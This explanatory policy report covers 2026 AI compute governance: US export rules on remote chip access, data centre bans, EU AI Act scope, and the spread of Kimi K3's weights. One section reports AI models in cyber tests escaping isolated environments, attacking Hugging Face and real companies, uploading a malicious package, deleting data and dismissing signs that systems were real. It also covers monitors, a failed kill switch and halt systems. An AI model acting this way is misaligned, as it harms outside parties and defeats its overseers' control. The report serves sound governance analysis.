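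The rule also covers chips already in place. Export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need a licence just as a shipment can. If a Malaysian data centre imported chips for local banks and later rented them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator would need a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster add that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule.

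Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would limit an operator's supply of new chips, so the threat is stronger against an operator that plans to expand than against one that already has all the chips it needs and a seven-year contract with a Chinese customer.

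BIS made one exception based on type of use, for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. These systems use a lot of compute, but BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. An operator that relies on the exception has to know what its customer is running, because a customer could rent chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night without any visible change to the building.

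The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence. This exemption depends on regular reporting, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. If the Brazilian developer wants its own cluster in São Paulo, its supplier must apply to BIS, whereas Amazon can import the same chips without a licence as long as the reports are filed. The developer may well rent from Amazon instead. The chips would still be in Brazil, but an American company would operate them, which would give Washington more control.

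BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule may face penalties, including import restrictions and a worse status in the export control system.

### What the threshold allows

A "significant volume" is more than 12 million TPP. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. With the same formula and assumptions as before, 758 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need only about 1.1 megawatts.

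| Quantity in the rules | TPP | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access threshold, 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Small orders under the Diffusion Rule, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Certification before first shipment, Diffusion Rule | 253 million | 16,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Default country allocation, Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

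The threshold is far below the scale of the largest models. The run for GPT-6 Astra took about 400 times as much compute as 758 H100s can deliver in 90 days, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is more than four times that 90-day amount. But TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't limit how long the chips can run. A customer that kept 758 H100s busy for a full year would reach about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU threshold, without its host needing a licence.

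The low threshold makes more sense as a defence against splitting a training run across data centres. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days while staying just under the threshold at each site, a Chinese developer would have to rent from 43 data centres. The rule adds up the compute of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one company owned all 43 sites and connected them for the run, they would almost certainly count as linked.

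The outcome is less clear if the 43 sites belong to 43 different hosts and the developer connects them itself. Each host would see a customer renting 700 chips and might know nothing of the other hosts. The rule depends on knowledge that no single host would have. Training this way would be inefficient, and 43 contracts are hard to keep secret, so the first evasion probably won't happen like this. This approach will get easier if distributed training methods improve.

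### Training and inference under the rule

In its summary of the rule, BIS says the reason for the restrictions is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced "SI" models on American chips. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in official documents.) The background section refers more broadly to computing power that can be used for "training or running" such models. The licence requirement also covers both uses, because it depends on how much compute the customer can use and where the customer has its headquarters. A host needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company whether the company uses them to train models or to answer users' questions.

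BIS had previously used a different test. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued a policy statement, summarised in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, that chips for AI training might require a licence if the supplier knew the resulting model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. To apply this test, a supplier had to know what the customer was computing and why. The new rule mostly relies on counting chips, which is much easier.

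Although the text treats training and inference alike, the threshold probably affects training more. A training run needs its chips to work together, which pushes a large customer over the limit at one site or across linked ones. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could serve users from 700 chips each in Jakarta, Warsaw and Dubai, with a different host in each city, and none of the three would necessarily need a licence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis similarly expects Chinese developers to move their training back to China and run inference abroad. If they do, a rule meant to limit Chinese training will also have moved it somewhere the United States can't inspect it or switch it off.

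This is still a forecast. The 90 days have not passed, and some existing contracts may survive because BIS will review licence applications case by case. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Companies are therefore taking the rule seriously, but the total doesn't measure how much less compute Chinese developers will have, since some of that business may move elsewhere.

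Gear Live, a technology site, sets out the critics' argument that customers whom American clouds turn away will go to Huawei or Alibaba instead, and that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries the same way. Huawei's output of AI chips is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, which limits how many can switch. The more serious objection is that finding out who is logging in to data centres on several continents is a bigger job than policing physical exports. Gear Live notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already stretched by its work on physical exports.

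### Disputes over authority

The 2009 and 2014 opinions put cloud computing outside the export rules, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that it can control remote access. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS that power explicitly, but the Senate did not take it up before the session ended. A sceptic can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

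The November rule avoids much of this difficulty because it does not regulate the rental itself. It requires a licence to ship or transfer a chip when the person doing so knows how the data centre will use it, although some summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. BIS has long controlled exports according to their end use, for example when goods are going to a missile programme. Wiley conclude that the rule considerably narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

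The rule is weakest legally in its treatment of data centres that already had Chinese customers. Their operators believed they were importing the chips lawfully and have not changed how they use them, so it is hard to identify a new transfer. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". A court may never decide the question, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency's rules, and an operator that depends on Nvidia's next chips has good reason not to sue the office that licenses them.

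There is also some doubt about who is in charge of the policy. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. This doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS has to interpret "linked data centres" and decide on the licences without having chosen the rule's wording.

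### From where the chips are to who uses them

In 2022 an exporter mainly had to ask whether its chips were going to China. Now it also has to ask who owns the buyer, who operates the data centre and who its large customers are. Policy towards the United Arab Emirates has changed in the same direction. A July 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but waives it for government agencies there, approved Emirati companies and listed American AI companies, so whether a chip needs a licence depends on the recipient, even within the same city.

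Place still matters under the remote access rule because the rule applies only to exports and transfers abroad. When an American supplier sells chips to a data centre in Texas, there is no export, so the operator can rent them to a Chinese company. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is a large gap if the aim is to deny Chinese developers compute, but Texas is the best place for their training runs if the aim is to keep them where the United States can watch and stop them. However, no export rule requires the operator to watch the runs, so the United States currently benefits little from their location.

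A control on users covers more of the relevant chips than a control on shipments, and it works even when the developer moves. It also requires far more information. A customs officer can count crates, but only the operator knows who its customers are. The November rule therefore depends largely on the cooperation of cloud companies, which earn money from the customers it requires them to refuse.

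### Bans on building data centres

A ban on construction is simpler, because once the authority refuses the permit there is no building to put chips in. Most of the bans so far are local, and their supporters are mainly concerned about the neighbourhood. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) found that opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

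Officials are moving the same way in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. In September the board of Loudoun County, the centre of the industry there, voted to pause new applications. In October a state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. The EU is trying disclosure instead of refusing new data centres. *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*, from the trade publication DCD, describes a proposal that would require operators to publish their energy and water efficiency.

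Local bans are weak controls on AI training. They rarely distinguish a data centre for training from one that stores bank records. A developer that cannot build in Loudoun County can build in another county or state and train the same model there. The federal government may also offer sites. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counts 17 projects for data centre campuses and 13 for broader AI infrastructure, on land where county zoning often has less force. If enough places refuse, good sites with spare electricity will become scarce and the largest clusters will take longer to build, but 41 measures in a country with more than 5,000 data centres are not yet enough to do that.

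The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026, would stop the construction of new AI data centres throughout the United States until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from the harms of AI, including harms to workers and the environment. Congress has not passed the bill. The usual objection is that developers would train abroad, beyond American oversight, and that the United States would lose its lead without protecting the public. To prevent this, the bill would also prohibit exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

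For new chips, the clause is a good answer. If the ban used the foreign direct product rule, as BIS's controls do, Nvidia could not ship them to a data centre in Malaysia, even directly from Taiwan. Other suppliers could not fill the gap soon. A country that wanted the chips could pass similar laws, and any training that then moved there would at least be subject to safeguards. With both parts of the bill in force, developers would have little new capacity to move to anywhere, and the main effect would be slower growth in AI compute in most of the world. China would be the exception, because it could keep building with its own chips and smuggled ones, though from a small base.

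The clause does much less about chips that are already abroad. The United States and China hold all but 18% of the world's AI compute. Even on Stanford HAI's lower estimate of the world total, that 18% is about 3 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as a 90-day run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need. These chips are spread over many sites and most are busy, but a rich American developer could outbid the present customers for some of them. Renting a chip that is already in Norway is not an export, just as it was not when Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia. To stop this, Congress would need something like the November rule, but for American developers. Existing American data centres would be even easier to use. They hold most of the world's AI compute, and a ban on new buildings would leave them open for large training runs throughout the moratorium.

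The export clause would also need enough political support to last. The Diffusion Rule limited chip sales to most countries but let allies buy fairly freely, and protests from industry and allied governments still helped to end it before anyone had to comply. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would cut off any ally without comparable laws, and few countries, if any, have laws that would clearly qualify. If a future Congress passed the moratorium but dropped the export clause to satisfy allies, developers could build their next clusters abroad, and the objection would be right.

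## Harm that occurs before a model is released

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model could do damage before its release, too early for most deployment controls to prevent it, and several models did such damage in 2026.

### Intrusions during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of that ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

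Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, then searched its own test records and found similar cases. It described three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth, from January, in a further search. In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

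In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

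Anthropic at first attributed these incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that explanation, attributing the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently.

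Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

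These incidents are the best evidence against relying on deployment control. A condition on release would have come too late to prevent the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during testing before release. The models in those tests were also less safe than the versions customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

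Stricter release rules could add to the harm that occurs before release. If a regulator requires proof of safety, developers must run more tests of dangerous abilities, and realistic tests require a model with its safeguards off. The tests may also miss dangerous behaviour, since Anthropic's pre-release auditing did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe. But the damage so far has been small compared with what criminals could do with the same models after release, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents.

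### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning (the part of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest training run on hold. The company added a monitoring system that raises the compute cost of the work it covers by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Under the new procedures, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the run.

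OpenAI stopped work again a month later. On 20 September its monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. This escape began in a training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

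OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Research models train without live internet access, and if one reaches the internet, the monitoring system automatically pauses the model's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

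OpenAI also built a central halt system, which its *Control Room* describes. The system connects every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, including the jobs that generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though noticing a problem and deciding what to do could take much longer. Output also stops if the halt system itself goes down.

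OpenAI's system for halting training runs works through its network, so the location of the machines makes little difference. A government with legal power over OpenAI could order it to halt a run in Texas or Norway without sending anyone to either place. As a backup, the host government could cut off the electricity, which would be slower and cruder but useful if OpenAI refused to act or its halt system failed.

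OpenAI currently decides for itself when to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common element of developers' policies, but each company writes its own policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of their internal safety group. Voluntary pauses also don't bind competitors. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that any leading developer should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a reinforcement learning run.

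### The EU's research exemption

In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's intrusions. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. How much further the office can go depends largely on Article 2, which defines the Act's scope.

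Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an escape puts an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview and the Commission's answer. An unnamed official accepted that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

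The wording favours Scannell, because the exemption depends on when the activity takes place, not on its consequences. The Commission could point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which fits a planned trial much better than an accident.

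The Commission may have a stronger argument in the duties OpenAI and Anthropic already have to assess and reduce serious risks from the models they sell in Europe. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

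If the Commission's reading prevails, its authority will depend on where the harm occurs. The Commission could act on a test in Texas that damages a European company, but not on an identical test that damages only American ones. It would also usually have to wait for a model to escape before it could act.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually have better models than their customers do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) put internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average early in the year. The gap can be longer for a single model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Employees may use an unreleased model for office work, programming or designing its successor. Researchers worry most about the last use, because models that do much of the work of building better models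 could advance faster than people can check them.

Internal use can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Only a limited number of staff had access, so the company was able to pause the model, build new tests from the failures and restore access later. Internal use worked as a cautious first stage of deployment, but outsiders learned about the failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them.

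Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

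Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but the model could still escape, the company's staff could misuse it, and thieves could steal its weights. Stricter release rules also give developers more reason to keep a model internal, particularly if they can profit from its work without selling access.

The AI Act may apply to some internal use. Pistillo bases this argument on the phrase "putting into service", which covers an AI system that a company supplies for its own use in the EU, such as an agent used by its employees. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model should be treated as if it were on the market when its developer builds it into such a system. The same recital, however, excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that serve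 "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because a company that uses a model to develop its next product is not doing purely scientific research, but he treats the whole question as open.

Even on a broad reading of the AI Act, the EU's authority depends on where people use the model or its output. If OpenAI staff in Dublin used an internal agent running in Texas, the Act could apply to it. If the company kept both the agent and its results away from European staff and customers, the Act would probably not apply, wherever the agent was trained.

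California's law on large AI developers, Senate Bill 53, covers internal use more directly. It requires a large developer to assess and manage catastrophic risks from its own use of its most advanced models, whether or not it releases them.

### Authority over the site or over the developer

The harm described so far is a good reason to regulate a model before release, but a weaker reason to regulate it by where it is trained. Testing a model means running it, which takes far fewer chips than training and can happen somewhere else. An outside company built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, and the British government's institute ran its own tests. A permit for the original training run would not necessarily have covered any of these tests.

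The evidence is also in the company's records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity to check for further incidents. METR's investigators have access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information with them. An inspector who counted the chips in the data centre would have learned almost nothing about what the models had done.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which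 depends on how a company behaves, not on the building where it trained its model.

In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court to order the company to adopt safeguards. Such an order could also cover OpenAI's tests outside California, because the company itself would have to obey it. Both cases rely on general powers and began after the harm. Consumer protection law is also not well suited to break-ins at another company's database, though it would suit misleading claims about safety better.

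*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes placing duties on the large companies that develop the most advanced models, instead of on each model or each use. A developer's spending on AI research could determine whether the rules apply. A regulator could then examine the company's security, testing and internal use together, much as a bank supervisor examines a whole bank and not only the loans it has already made. The developer could not avoid the rules by training in another country or delaying a release.

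A spending threshold could miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distillation. Rules of this kind also depend on a government that has power over the developer and is willing to use it. The United States can compel OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions, but it has far less power over Moonshot AI in China.

The place of training matters more when the developer's home government can't or won't act. Suppose the Brazilian developer from the earlier example is testing its model in the Norwegian data centre, and the model escapes and breaks into a German company's systems. Brazil could order the developer to stop such tests everywhere. If Brazil did nothing, Norway could still shut down the test and seize the machines, although the developer might repeat the test in Canada. Germany could open a criminal investigation, but would need help from Norway or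 Brazil to reach the machines or the staff. The United States usually has authority over both the leading American developers and the data centres they use, so it is hard to tell from the 2026 cases how much authority over the location adds.

### Agreed limits on capability

Developers could also agree among themselves on when to stop. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies set limits on how far a model may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

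A limit requires a measurement, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity. This is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

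perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. A compute threshold becomes looser as developers learn to train better models with the same number of operations, but a perplexity limit would not, because perplexity measures the result of training. The limit would also apply equally to the same weights whether they were trained in Texas, in Norway or across a hundred sites at once.

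Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer system. A workable limit would probably also need direct tests of dangerous abilities, which have already caused containment problems.

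Anthropic and OpenAI both support some form of coordinated slowdown. Anthropic wants it to be verifiable, and OpenAI's policy paper calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring. Without government involvement, an agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, and each would have to trust the others' figures. Outside evaluators could measure the models a company showed them, but they would also need a way to find undeclared models. Records of how much compute each company had used, and at which sites, would help them notice a large training run the company had not reported.

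## What happens once a model's weights are copied

Controls on a training run, whether they apply to the site or the developer, work only while someone can still decide who gets the weights. The main argument against location control is that this period can be very short. Training happens once, and a government's authority over the training site does not extend to copies that people later run elsewhere.

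How much this matters depends on how easy the file is to copy, how much hardware a copy needs, and whether anyone outside the company gets one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good test case. It is among the most capable models anyone can download, many companies other than Moonshot run it, and more than four months after its release there is still no agreement on where Moonshot trained it.

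### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered access through its own service, but it held back the weights until 27 July, so K3 was in effect a closed model for eleven days. Outsiders could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

On 27 July Moonshot posted K3's weights on Hugging Face. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

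The White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips on 22 July, in the middle of the eleven days. The training run was already over by then, so shutting down the chips used for it would not have prevented the release. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have done that.

### Disputed accounts of the training

Moonshot named the chips it used for two earlier models, K2 and K2.5. It appears not to have named those it used for K3, and other people's accounts conflict.

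Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. Kratsios published no evidence that Moonshot had access to the chips or trained models on them, as The Next Web pointed out in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". He also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which China's Commerce Ministry rejected in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers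 Reporter’s Question* (2026).

At the end of July, Bloomberg published a different account, which Reuters summarised as an agreement that let Moonshot use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Bloomberg's sources said this cluster supplied a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models, but that doesn't establish that K3 used all 20,000 chips or used no others. The Next Web added that several sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it declined to say which chips were involved. The chips' location is also unclear, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent foreign-owned chips overseas and sublease them to customers in China. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it had separate access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought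 them.

The Information cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Tom's Hardware's summary of that report, says the Blackwells belonged to two Chinese firms. Neither firm reportedly had enough for the run, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across their data centres. If that is right, K3 was trained across several sites.

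The only published technical evidence comes from the weights. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers without completely erasing the pattern. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) recovered traces of this pattern from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. K3 matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152 cores, and a test on real Blackwell chips confirmed the match. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

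This is strong evidence that Moonshot started K3 on Blackwell chips. It makes an account based only on H200s hard to believe, and it fits the GB300s in Kratsios's post better than the eight-chip servers, which normally contain 148-core B200s or B300s. But the traces identify only the chip that created the initial numbers. Moonshot could have started the run on one cluster and continued it on another, so several of the accounts could be partly true. Unemployment Labs also stress that their findings don't show where the chips were, how Moonshot got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules.

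The legal position depends on those missing facts, because in the first half of 2026 it was still legal to rent Blackwells in Thailand, but selling them to a Chinese company required a licence even there. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that BIS is formally investigating Chinese firms' access to advanced chips. Officials have also held preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the entity list, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. Either step could hurt Moonshot and its suppliers. The outcome makes no difference to someone who has already downloaded K3, because the weights are the same whether the chips were in Thailand or in China.

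### What it takes to copy and run K3

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes of eight bits each, so at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed inside the industry, K3 takes

(1.56 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ (10 × 10⁹) = 1,248 seconds

or about 21 minutes. A household with a 100-megabit connection would need about 35 hours and could keep the result on a portable drive. The file would be 5.6 terabytes if Moonshot had stored every weight in the usual 16 bits, but it trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in four.

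Running the model is harder than copying it, because the chips have to hold all the weights in memory at once, even though they use only a small part of them at a time. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its own model, explains that K3 contains 896 groups of weights, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or 4%. The minimum number of chips depends on how much memory each one has, and newer chips have more.

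According to Northflank (2026), a cloud company, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a production service and has not published a minimum. Smaller set-ups also work. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions for hosts, uses 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for each copy of the model, and NVIDIA (2026) lists eight GB300s as its test hardware.

| Task | Chips |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of K3 (NVIDIA's test hardware) | 8 GB300s |
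| Run one copy (NVIDIA's instructions) | 16 GB200s or 32 H200s |
| Run one copy (Moonshot's recommendation) | 64 or more |
| Train K3 (Unemployment Labs' estimate) | 2,000–3,000 Blackwells for two to three months |
| Moonshot's reported agreement with Alibaba | about 20,000 |

The 20,000 chips in the Alibaba agreement are about 310 times the 64 recommended. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because the 20,000 may have done much besides training K3. Unemployment Labs estimated the size of the final training run from the number of active parameters and the amount of training data. Their range is wide, at 1,000 to 8,000 chips, but the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 for the older model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed 2,048. By their best estimate, training took roughly 125 to 190 times as many chips as the 16 GB200s in Nvidia's instructions for running one copy.

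The machines that run a copy of a model are much harder to find than the ones that trained it. If they used as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus, 64 chips would need just under 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 households. They would fit easily into an ordinary data centre without visibly changing the building. The remote access rule begins to apply at 758 H100s, more than ten times as many.

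One copy of a model can serve only a limited number of people at once. That capacity is enough for a criminal group or a research laboratory, but a service with millions of users needs many copies and many chips to run them.

### Chinese models on American chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A developer that keeps its weights closed has to find more chips or turn customers away, but Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights "unlock[s] all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

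On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at Moonshot's price. One host, Umans, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it had the model running the same day, without a partnership with Moonshot. Nvidia needs a licence to sell Blackwell chips to Moonshot, but since 20 August it has offered K3 running on Blackwells on its own website.

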